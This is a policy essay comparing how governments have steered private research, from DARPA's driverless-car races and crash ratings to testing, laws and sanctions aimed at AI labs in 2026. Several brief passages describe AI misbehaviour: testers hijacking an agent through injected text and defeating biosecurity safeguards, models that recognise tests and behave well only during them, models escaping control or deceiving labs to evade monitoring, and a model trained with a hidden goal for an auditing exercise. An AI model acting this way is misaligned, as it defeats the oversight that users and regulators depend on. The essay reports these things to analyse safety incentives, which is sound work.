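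The contest probably cost the government very little. *Status report on the first round of the NIST post-quantum cryptography standardization* (Alagic, Alperin-Sheriff and colleagues, 2019) has 12 authors, which suggests a small team, although other staff may have helped. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, including overheads, 12 people would cost $3.6 million a year. Even if each of the 69 accepted designs took only one person-year, the entrants would have done 69 person-years of work before the analysis began, almost six times what those 12 people do in a year. But this is not a leverage ratio, because many entrants worked at universities, and governments already paid their salaries.

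Some of this research would have happened anyway. Cryptographers had held conferences on quantum-resistant methods since 2006, and Google tested one in its Chrome browser several months before the call. Fear of quantum computers was growing too. *Tango with Quantum*, by NIST's Chen and Moody, quotes a 2015 estimate by the mathematician Michele Mosca that quantum computers had a one in seven chance of breaking some fundamental encryption by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. The contest mainly gave researchers common requirements, a deadline and a reason to examine one another's designs. Without it, companies might have adopted many incompatible methods that few people had tested.

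### Driverless-car races

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the American military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. To encourage the necessary research, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to finish a 142-mile desert race within ten hours. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off and the best covered about seven miles.

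The next day DARPA announced another race for 2005 (DARPA, 2014), and it later doubled the prize. Applications rose from 106 to 195. This time four vehicles finished the 132-mile course within the time limit, and a fifth finished the following day. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. DARPA (2006) told Congress that the race had cost about $7.8 million plus the $2 million prize. *Eyes on the Prize*, a magazine article from the time by Tweney, gives DARPA's own estimate as $22 million, which may cover both races.

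There is no reliable total for what the teams spent. DARPA did not let them charge expenses to government contracts, so they relied on sponsors, universities and volunteers. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, told Tweney that its car had cost about $500,000. If all 43 semi-finalists had spent that much, the total would be $21.5 million, and if they averaged half as much, it would be about $11 million. Stanford had wealthy sponsors, including Volkswagen, so the lower figure may be more realistic. Neither total includes the time of more than 1,000 people on those teams or anything spent by the other 152 applicants. The totals are between about 1.1 and 2.2 times DARPA's $9.8 million, or between 0.5 and 1 times the $22 million estimate of public money.

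The prize money cannot explain this spending, since $2 million divided among the 195 applicants comes to about $10,000 each. A sponsor of the Stanford team said that even losing teams gained partners, publicity and contacts at DARPA. But Thrun said he had been able to raise the money because the race was a unique event, and that he could not have done so for a fifth or a twenty-fifth race.

Several companies built on the results. Oshkosh, a truck maker whose vehicle had finished fifth, demonstrated a military supply truck with its technology three months later. David Hall, who had entered with a rotating laser sensor of his own design, sold later versions through his company Velodyne. In 2009 Google recruited Thrun and Chris Urmson, another leading competitor, to start the project that became Waymo, according to the car blog Car Revs Daily. A decade after the last race, Defense Media Network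 reported that many of the people leading self-driving car development had taken part.

Google invested in driverless cars four years after Stanford's victory, probably sooner than it would have without the races. The races gave companies experienced people to hire and showed publicly that the problem was solvable. But they were not the only cause. DARPA had been funding Thrun's research for more than eight years, so earlier grants had paid for some of the expertise that won the prize. Better sensors and faster computers would have made driverless cars more practical in any case, and Google presumably saw a large market.

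### A threatened tax on electricity

In the 1960s American electric utilities did little joint research and relied on equipment manufacturers to develop new technology. The chairman of the Federal Power Commission urged them in 1963 to organise a research programme, and they formed a council that sponsored studies. In 1965 a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the north-east, according to EPRI Journal's *An Enduring Mission* (2022). Yet at the start of the 1970s the council was spending only $7 million to $10 million a year.

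Two senators, Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings, then proposed a federal agency to do the research, funded by a tax on each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Magnuson chaired the committee that would consider the bill. According to EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978), Shearon Harris, president of the utilities' main trade association, told the committee in March 1972 that the utilities would set up their own institute. The senators gave him a year, and Harris promised to return to Washington and support the bill if the industry failed.

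He then used the deadline to persuade utility executives, many of whom wanted to know how soon a research contribution would produce something their customers noticed. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) began work in January 1973 with one employee, its president Chauncey Starr. By early 1978 it had about 420 staff, more than 900 projects and a budget of about $220 million a year. Prices had risen by about half since 1972, so in real terms EPRI's budget was at least 14 times the old council's.

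The threat cost taxpayers almost nothing beyond the time of the senators and their staff, so a leverage ratio would be enormous but not very informative. Electricity customers paid instead. Before going to the Senate, Harris had persuaded the association of state regulators to back the plan, which helped utilities recover the cost through their rates. For households, this was much like a small tax, except that the utilities gained control over how the money was spent.

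Not all of EPRI's budget added to total research spending. EPRI took over existing projects, and individual utilities may have cut their own research. Harris also worried that a large institute would give manufacturers less reason to invest, and argued that it should concentrate on longer, riskier projects that manufacturers would avoid.

Starr considered the blackout the real origin of EPRI, and a study by the utilities' own council had called for $30 billion of research by the end of the century. But the blackout happened six years before the bill and had not led to anything on this scale. The oil crisis of late 1973 helps explain why the budget grew so quickly, though it came too late to explain the founding. The main evidence for the bill's influence comes from EPRI itself, which might be expected to prefer a story about its founders' foresight. A note it prepared for its advisers, EPRI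 (1981), also describes the institute as an alternative to the Senate's tax.

The effect of each threat depended on how companies could protect themselves from it. MITI's bill to concentrate Japanese industry had pushed Honda into making cars, because the company could protect itself by starting before the law passed. The utilities could protect themselves from the electricity tax by paying for research, which was what the senators wanted. The senators had also set a deadline for creating an institute, and both sides could easily tell whether it had been met.

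Because funding EPRI was voluntary, power plant owners who didn't contribute could still benefit from much of its research. A tax would have avoided this weakness. In 1981 EPRI's 650 sponsors owned about 70% of the country's generating capacity, so the owners of the other 30% weren't paying.

### Signals that companies stopped believing

Governments often announce a priority and then abandon it. In 1980, under President Carter, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. It started with $20 billion and a production target equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. President Reagan, who took office the next year, preferred to leave energy to the market, and the corporation closed in 1986, far short of its target. Companies had already been cancelling projects. Falling oil prices were probably the larger reason, but a company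 deciding whether to build a plant also had to consider whether a later administration would continue the support.

A study of energy research from the same period suggests that companies had learned to be cautious. Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 firms and asked how they would respond to changes in federal funding. David and colleagues report that an extra public dollar led the firms to add six cents of their own over two years and nothing after that. When the government cut a dollar, the firms cut 25 cents of their own spending over two years and another 19 cents in the third. Companies may have doubted that increases would last while expecting cuts to be permanent. But stopping a project is also easier than starting one, so distrust may not fully explain the difference.

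Military promises weakened more gradually. From the 1980s, reforms opened more of the Pentagon's later orders to competition, and a 1994 law moved purchasing towards ordinary commercial products. This may have saved money, but a company that won a research contract could be less confident of selling the result. Belenzon and Cioaca found that research contracts drew in less private research as this happened. They suggest that the change contributed to a wider retreat from science by American companies, which cut the share of their research and development spending that went to research from 31% in 1986 to 20% in 2015. Other causes, such as competition from imports, could explain much of that fall.

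Even the prizes for DARPA's popular races were uncertain for a time. In October 2006 the agency announced that the next race, through a mock city, would have no cash prizes, apparently because Congress had changed the law, according to an archived Wikipedia article from that year. It later restored them, and six vehicles finished in November 2007. The larger promise behind the races, that the military would buy unmanned vehicles, was not kept. The Army's main programme for new combat vehicles, which was to include unmanned ones, ended in 2009, and in 2015 the military was nowhere near the one-third share that Congress had wanted. By then Google and others were working for civilian customers and no longer depended on military orders.

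By contrast, NIST's quantum contest began in the last weeks of the Obama administration, continued under Trump and produced its first standards under Biden. It was cheap, followed a familiar procedure and had no obvious political opponents. But NIST also removed safety from the agenda of its AI consortium about a year after launching it, so companies have to consider whether the next government will care about the subject as well as the agency's reputation.

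## Testing, draft laws and sanctions as signals to AI labs

NIST's encryption contests attracted researchers partly because the agency's next steps were predictable. AI labs have had much less information about what governments will do next. By late 2026 governments were testing the labs' models and drafting laws about them, and the Pentagon had punished one lab for limiting how its model could be used. These signals moved research towards safety only if they made safety research more profitable for a lab.

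### Testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, test leading models under agreements that the labs sign voluntarily. A lab gives the testers early access, sometimes including a version that does not refuse requests, so they can measure what the model can do. The testers check whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and they try to get past the lab's safeguards. They report their findings to the lab but cannot stop a release, and the lab decides what to fix.

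By June 2026 the American centre had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered a compulsory review that spring, and a senior official spoke of releasing such models only after "they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June only invited companies to give the government early access.

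According to OpenAI, the American testers found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, soon after its release in July 2025. OpenAI's engineers at first considered the holes harmless, but by combining them with text that hijacked the agent, the testers could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

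The British institute tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of these safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, some of which described methods that defeated the safeguards across a wide range of questions. In response, OpenAI changed its software and its enforcement policies and retrained some of its monitoring models.

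A repair that takes a day is ordinary debugging, but retraining a monitor and inviting the testers to attack it again is closer to safety research. OpenAI might have done less of that work without outsiders looking for weaknesses. However, OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and a company is unlikely to publicize a fault it decided not to fix.

A lab that knows what testers will measure has good reason to work on that. Carmakers responded to crash tests in this way. In 2012 an American institute funded by insurers began crashing the driver's front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings, and only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. The AI institutes do much of their testing on biological and cyber misuse, so labs have more reason to work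 on safeguards there than to study harms that build up over months or that nobody knows how to measure. A model may also learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them, in which case a better score would not be evidence of better behaviour elsewhere.

### CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Force

Neither institute can block a model, so their test results matter to a lab mainly if customers, investors or politicians hear about them. In the United States they now hear very little. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News). Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

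The centre had other problems. It had recently taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute, NIST, has been running it since.

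Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the centre might get more attention and money closer to the president.

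Both outcomes are possible, but neither gives labs a clear reason to do more research. A lab that expects officials to weigh test results against its standing with the White House may find that good relations help it more than research does. A finding that reaches the president could still matter more than a report on a government website, if he takes it seriously. According to the *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in the same month he signed a safety accord with the labs.

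In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told Michael to set up a way to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

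A reporting system could give labs a financial reason to do safety research if the government acted on the reports, for example by buying only from labs whose record was improving. The Force has announced no such policy. Labs might also hesitate to tell Michael about their failures, because he led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic before it sanctioned the company.

### What the EU code and California's law require

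The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies either way, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

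A lab can meet most of that chapter's requirements with methods it already has, for instance by writing a safety framework and protecting its model weights. The harder parts require the lab to evaluate its most capable models with state-of-the-art methods and estimate when future models will reach higher levels of risk. It also has to consider a model's abilities and tendencies, including any tendency to deceive people. Researchers have no settled way to measure such tendencies, so a lab that took this requirement seriously would need to develop one.

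The reference to the state of the art also means the standard rises as the field improves. If one lab publishes a better test for deception, the others may have to adopt it. This could draw more labs into the research, but it could also tempt a lab to keep a new test secret, because publishing it would raise the standard the lab has to meet.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is easier to satisfy. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they assess catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state, but they choose their own thresholds for when a model counts as dangerous. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but they later removed it, according to CSIS, so the final law only makes developers disclose whether they used any. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic spent on research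 and development every half hour in early 2026.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois went further than California by requiring outside evaluation. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that all of them involved a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risks. The strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. These modest laws may stop labs from abandoning their current practices, but they give labs little reason to do additional research.

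### The FRONTIER Act

Two Republicans and a Democrat, among others, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. About five companies are that large. The bill would not require any share of research to go to safety. Its definition of AI development spending combines training, security and evaluation, so a company's declared total would not show how much went to safety.

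Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, have a third party assess their risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The largest would also need continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization". These organisations would have the clearest reason to invest in research. To get a licence, they would need a plan for keeping their methods up to date. They could lose it if new technology made those methods obsolete, or if a model they had approved proved too dangerous. The labs would probably pay for much of this research through the auditors' fees.

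The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a serious chance that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A lab could therefore pass by making the model either safer or more useful, so capability research would sometimes help it pass as much as safety research would.

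Incident reporting creates a similar problem. A lab would have 72 hours to report that a model had escaped its control, or had deceived the lab to get around monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Labs would have a new reason to prevent escapes, which are hard to overlook. But a lab that is bad at detecting deception would find fewer cases to report than one that is good at it, and might look safer.

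At its strongest, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, initially for 45 days, if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. If an order covered everything Anthropic sold, 45 days would cost it about $4 billion in revenue at the rate of early 2026. Suppose the company thinks the bill has a one in four chance of becoming law, and that more safety research would remove a one in a hundred chance of a suspension. The research would then save it an expected $10 million. That is less than 1% of what it would spend on safety in 2026 if safety received 6% of its research budget, the share it estimated for compute. The probabilities are invented and the calculation leaves out lost customers and fines, but it shows that even a severe penalty can give a lab little reason to fund safety research if the lab doubts the penalty will ever apply.

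The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), has not become law. By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not taken up any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unless Congress passes the act before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

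AI bills may get a better hearing in the new Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) cites Reuters on plans to require independent testing of advanced systems. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found the party undecided on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, while some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Trump could also veto a bill. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

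### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, which had run the driverless-car races, used a similar contest for computer security. From 2023 to 2025, its AI Cyber Challenge invited teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, the seven semi-finalists won $2 million each, and the top three teams in the final shared $8.5 million, for a total of $29.5 million. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize.

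The AI labs helped but did not compete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 per team, and offered technical advice. At full price, the credits were worth about 4% of the prize money. The contest therefore redirected university researchers and security firms but had little effect on the labs' budgets, except perhaps by showing them that companies would pay for automatic repairs.

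Only some of this work counts as safety research. Repairing software reduces the harm that criminals could do with AI, but a system that finds flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The format would suit safety research better if organisers hid the flaws inside an AI model. Anthropic tried this on a small scale in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. A public contest of this kind would have a clear winner, as DARPA's did, though a team that can find a planted goal might miss one that arose by accident.

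### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. When talks failed in February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could sabotage or spy on military systems. Contractors also had to stop using Claude in military work.

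The government's position had some merit. Officials argued that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how to use a lawful tool, without a veto from a private supplier. They pointed out that the law already restricts surveillance of Americans. They also argued that a company able to change its model after delivery might interfere with an operation it disapproved of. A commander who relies on the model would want to rule that out, even if the company had never threatened to do it.

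The courts have disagreed about whether this justified the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

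The case shows that the American government can put heavy pressure on a lab. The contract was worth at most about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The larger threat was losing other customers who sell to the military, and Anthropic's executives told a court in March that those losses could reach billions of dollars. Sumitomo Metals could resist MITI because it had months of coal in reserve, but a software company cannot build up a similar reserve to replace lost customers.

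Other labs may have concluded from the government's action against Anthropic that insisting on safety limits is risky, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action, so the government could punish one lab and still have models to use. But OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits, although critics thought they were weaker. Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Anthropic's revenue continued to grow. A rival could reasonably conclude that refusing publicly is dangerous but that it can negotiate some limits quietly.

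Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use the company's models, not how much safety research the company did, so it did not directly change the return on that research. It may have an indirect effect, because much alignment research aims to give developers reliable control over how their models behave, and the appeals court has accepted such control as a reason to distrust the supplier in military work. The Pentagon presumably wants reliable models too, so a lab could still sell it safety research that left the military in control.

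### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the government ordered Anthropic to block access to two advanced models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens. The order had a clear security rationale, because a foreign intelligence service could use a model that finds thousands of software vulnerabilities. But it also cut off ordinary foreign customers, who had done nothing suspicious.

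Export controls could steer research if a lab could win back foreign customers by making its model safer. Anthropic would then have had a strong reason to develop safeguards that let those customers use its model to write software but not to attack other people's systems. If officials look only at what a model can do, a lab can't regain access to the market by improving its safeguards. Labs might also become more reluctant to publish their own test results, since people knew about Mythos's abilities largely because Anthropic had described them.

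### How the signals combine

The amounts at stake differ enormously. The comparison below uses Anthropic's revenue and research spending in the first half of 2026.

| Act | What a lab could lose | Scale for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Under half an hour of research spending |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of annual turnover | About $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Sales of a suspended model, plus fines | Up to $4 billion in 45 days |
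| Pentagon designation | Military contracts and some contractors' business | Billions, by the company's own estimate |

Better tests and safeguards would reduce the chance of a European fine or an American suspension, although careful paperwork might too. Safety research would not have prevented the designation, because Anthropic could have avoided it only by giving up its limits.

Some American signals also conflict. The Super Intelligence Force wants labs to report incidents, but the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the force, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent incidents. A lab that investigates its own failures creates the records that the commission will demand, so its lawyers may prefer that it write less down. The FRONTIER Act would replace parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so a lab cannot be sure which audit or reporting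 rules will last long enough to justify new research.

The EU gives labs the steadiest reason to do safety research, mainly on ways of measuring risk. Testing by the British and American institutes adds a reason to work on safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, though the American testing gives a weaker one now that CAISI keeps its results private. The Pentagon's action and the export directive make it riskier for labs to set limits on customers or publish alarming results. A lab could respond to all of these by improving the safeguards that governments test, keeping quiet about what else its models can do and letting the Pentagon decide how to use them militarily.

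## How industries were brought to study the harms of their own products

An AI lab that publishes alarming findings about its own model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, risks restrictions on selling it. Companies in older industries took a similar risk when they studied the harm their products might cause. Most research gives a company something to sell, but a study of harm may drive away customers or give an opponent evidence in court. Even so, governments have persuaded carmakers, drug companies and engine makers to pay for such studies. Cigarette makers also paid for them, but used the research to delay action on smoking.

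### The incentive not to know

Around 1970 Ford crash-tested prototypes of the Pinto, a small car, and found that a rear-end collision could rupture the fuel tank. It sold the car without fixing the problem. In 1978 a California jury that had heard about the tests ordered Ford to pay a badly burned passenger $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The jury was punishing Ford for ignoring what it knew, but a manager at another company could have concluded that Ford would have been safer in court if it had never run the tests.

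An invented example shows how a company can lose money by studying whether its product is harmful. The study costs $5 million and has a 30% chance of finding harm. A reassuring result would be worth $10 million to the company. A finding of harm would let the company fix the product, which is worth $20 million to it, but would cost it $80 million in lost customers and lawsuits. On average, the company loses $16 million by running the study, even if the fix would save the public far more.

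The study becomes worthwhile for the company if outsiders are going to discover the harm anyway. The company then loses the $80 million whether or not it does the study, and gains $8 million on average by doing it. A government can therefore give the company a reason to do the study by testing the product itself. It can also reward the company whatever the study finds, or have independent researchers do the work so that managers can't stop it when the results look bad.

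### Experimental safety cars

In February 1970, the US Department of Transportation called for experimental safety vehicles, according to Toyota's company history. At the time, about 60% of people killed in American road accidents were inside a vehicle. The main target was a family car whose occupants could survive hitting a barrier at 50 miles per hour.

The government paid two companies from outside the car industry, AMF and the aircraft maker Fairchild, to build prototypes. *United States Esv Program Status* (Slechter, 1972) reports on the crash tests of both prototypes. General Motors delivered two cars built to the government's specifications for a total of $1, according to the Chicago Auto Show, which exhibited the car in 1972. Foreign makers, including Toyota, Nissan, Honda, Volvo, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, developed their own prototypes.

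These companies had good commercial reasons to take part. A 1966 law allowed the US government to set safety standards for every new car sold in the country, and a company that joined could learn what future standards might require and try to influence them. At one of the programme's conferences, a speaker who sided with the manufacturers asked for a moratorium on proposed rules that conflicted with the programme's findings. Even genuine research on harm can therefore delay regulation.

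Critics accused General Motors and Ford of trying to show that safe cars were impractical. The car General Motors delivered was more than 18 feet long and weighed about 4,700 pounds (2.1 tonnes), which gave the critics some support. But the specifications also encouraged heavy cars, so the result doesn't prove bad faith.

The programme's clearest results came from Europe. Volvo based much of its 240, launched in 1974, on its experimental car. Mercedes-Benz built more than 30 test vehicles and used them to develop anti-lock brakes and airbags, which it later put into production cars. Both companies already advertised safety and would have done some of this work anyway, but the American call gave them a common target and regular conferences where they had to show their progress. In a speech, the Department of Transportation contrasted this openness with the old habit of companies and countries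 keeping safety advances to themselves.

The US government later built a second group of safety cars itself. According to Jalopnik's *How The U.S. Government Killed The Safest Car Ever Built*, they were safer than anything on the road in the late 1970s, but about ten years later the government secretly shredded all but two. No manufacturer had committed to using the designs, and customers had no easy way to tell how much safer such a car would be.

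### Published crash ratings

In 1978 the US road safety agency set up a programme to tell buyers how well new cars protected people in a crash. It bought new cars, crashed them into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, five more than the legal standard required, and published what happened to the dummies inside. From 1993 it rated each car from one to five stars. A manufacturer could no longer protect itself by not testing its cars, because the government would test them and tell buyers the results.

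The best early evidence on whether ratings matched real safety came from Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency. In 1994 he compared test scores with deaths in actual head-on collisions between cars whose drivers both wore seat belts. Both drivers were in the same accident, so differences in roads or speeds between accidents mattered much less. After he allowed for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex, the driver of a car with a good score was about 20% to 25% less likely to die than the driver of a car with a poor one.

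Kahane also found that scores improved from the 1979 to the 1991 models, while the risk of death in such collisions fell by a similar 20% to 25%. The largest falls came soon after testing began. This suggests that manufacturers changed their designs in response, though new safety standards and general progress in engineering may have contributed.

Manufacturers also designed cars for the specific tests, as the insurers' passenger-side crashes described earlier showed. A fixed test loses influence once most cars score well on it. By the mid-2000s nearly every new car earned four or five stars for frontal crashes, so manufacturers had little to gain from further research on frontal crashes. The agency introduced harder tests for the 2011 models. Ratings can keep steering research only if somebody keeps changing what they measure, using evidence from real accidents.

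### Six extra months for studying medicines in children

Drug companies used to do little research on children, who are a small market for most medicines and difficult to study. Doctors often had to guess a child's dose from an adult's. In 1997 Congress began offering companies six more months without generic competition for a drug if they complete studies in children that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requests in writing. The extension also covers the drug's sales to adults, which usually bring in most of the revenue.

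Research increased quickly. *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* counts more than 300 studies and 148 drug label changes between 1998 and May 2008. About half of the studies tested whether a drug worked in children, a third examined how the body absorbs and removes it, and a fifth examined safety. GAO found that about 87% of the drugs that earned an extension under the 2002 version of the law had their labels changed, so doctors got useful information from most of the studies.

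Companies may have been planning some of this work anyway. By August 2010 the FDA had issued 394 written requests for studies in children, 320 of them after a company proposed the studies, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. But companies had done so few such studies before 1997 that most of the increase was probably work they had not already planned.

The reward depends on how well a drug sells, not on how much children need the research. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, estimated what four companies gained:

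| Cancer drug | Trials in children | Revenue from the extra six months | New use in children approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruxolitinib | 2 | $741 million | No |
| Dasatinib | 5 | $389 million | Yes |
| Sunitinib | 2 | $65 million | No |
| Eribulin | 3 | $42 million | No |

The 12 trials cost the companies $156 million, including the cost of tying up their capital, and the extensions brought in $1,237 million, or about $8 for every dollar spent. Eribulin's maker roughly broke even if its trials cost the average amount. These four drugs may not be typical, because Sarpatwari and colleagues chose drugs that a publicly supported network of children's cancer specialists had helped test. They also had to estimate how quickly generic drugs would have taken over the market.

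Patients, insurers and public health programmes pay higher prices for six months. The leverage ratio looks infinite only because the government pays nothing for the trials directly. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines* reports an estimate that a six-month extension for three classes of drugs cost Utah's public insurance programme for people on low incomes $2.2 million over 18 months, which would come to about $430 million nationally. The public could have paid for all the trials of the four cancer drugs with a fraction of what the companies earned.

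Companies can also refuse to do the studies. Between 2002 and 2005 they accepted 173 of 214 requests to study drugs still under patent, and nobody was studying the drugs they turned down. The FDA referred nine of the refused drugs to a non-profit foundation, which had funded no studies by December 2005. The FDA had told Congress in 2001 that the incentive was highly effective but left some types of drugs and some age groups poorly studied. Drugs already facing generic competition were an obvious gap, since the company had no monopoly to extend.

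Since 2003 the FDA has also been able to require studies in children for many new drugs. Of 768 products whose labels gained information on children between 2002 and 2019, 63% did so under this requirement, 21% under the incentive and 16% under both, according to *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients*. Congress has therefore had to consider why it should reward companies for research that the FDA can require, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*. One answer is that the requirement generally covered only the disease for which a company was seeking approval in adults. Children rarely get the cancers that adults get, so for many years the incentive was the main way to get cancer drugs tested in children.

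A company earns the extension whatever the trials show about its drug, which removes much of the incentive to avoid finding out about harms. GlaxoSmithKline, for example, earned it in 2002 by testing its antidepressant Paxil on children. The trials had not shown that Paxil worked for depression in children. The company did not make all the results public, and New York's attorney general sued it in 2004. That year the FDA combined 24 trials of antidepressants in children and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those taking the drugs, twice the rate among those taking a placebo. It responded by putting its strongest warning on the drugs' labels.

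The FDA could do this because it already had the companies' data. Scientific journals would have been a poor substitute. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues found in 2006 that journals had published only 113 of the 253 studies companies submitted for the extension between 1998 and 2004.

### The Health Effects Institute

By the late 1970s, American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust each other's research on exhaust fumes. The Clean Air Act required manufacturers to show that new emission controls did not create an unreasonable risk to health, so they needed studies the agency would believe. In 1980 the two sides founded the Health Effects Institute in Boston. It receives half of its core funds from the EPA and half from the motor industry, according to *Health Effects Institute (United States)* (Heierbacher, 2010).

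The cost to the public is small. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists a $25 million agency grant for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year. If the industry matches this and would otherwise have spent nothing on such research, the leverage ratio is 1.

Several rules limit the sponsors' influence over the science. The directors do not work for the sponsors. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results and publishes its commentary with each report. Health Effects Institute (2025), the latest annual report, lists the members of both committees, all of whom worked at universities. It also lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors, so no single company can do much damage by leaving. HEI Energy's *Our mission* describes similar rules for the institute's research on oil and gas, including checking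 committee members for bias and a promise to communicate all results.

The Health Effects Institute also avoids taking positions on policy. According to the institute's slides, its board worries that people would otherwise see later results as a defence of its earlier opinions.

These rules faced their hardest test after 1997, when the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, which come from engines, power stations and other sources. The EPA relied heavily on two studies. Harvard's Six Cities study had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The American Cancer Society's study found a similar pattern among more than 500,000 people. Industry groups and members of Congress wanted to check the data, but Harvard's researchers, who had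 promised the participants confidentiality, refused to publish their records.

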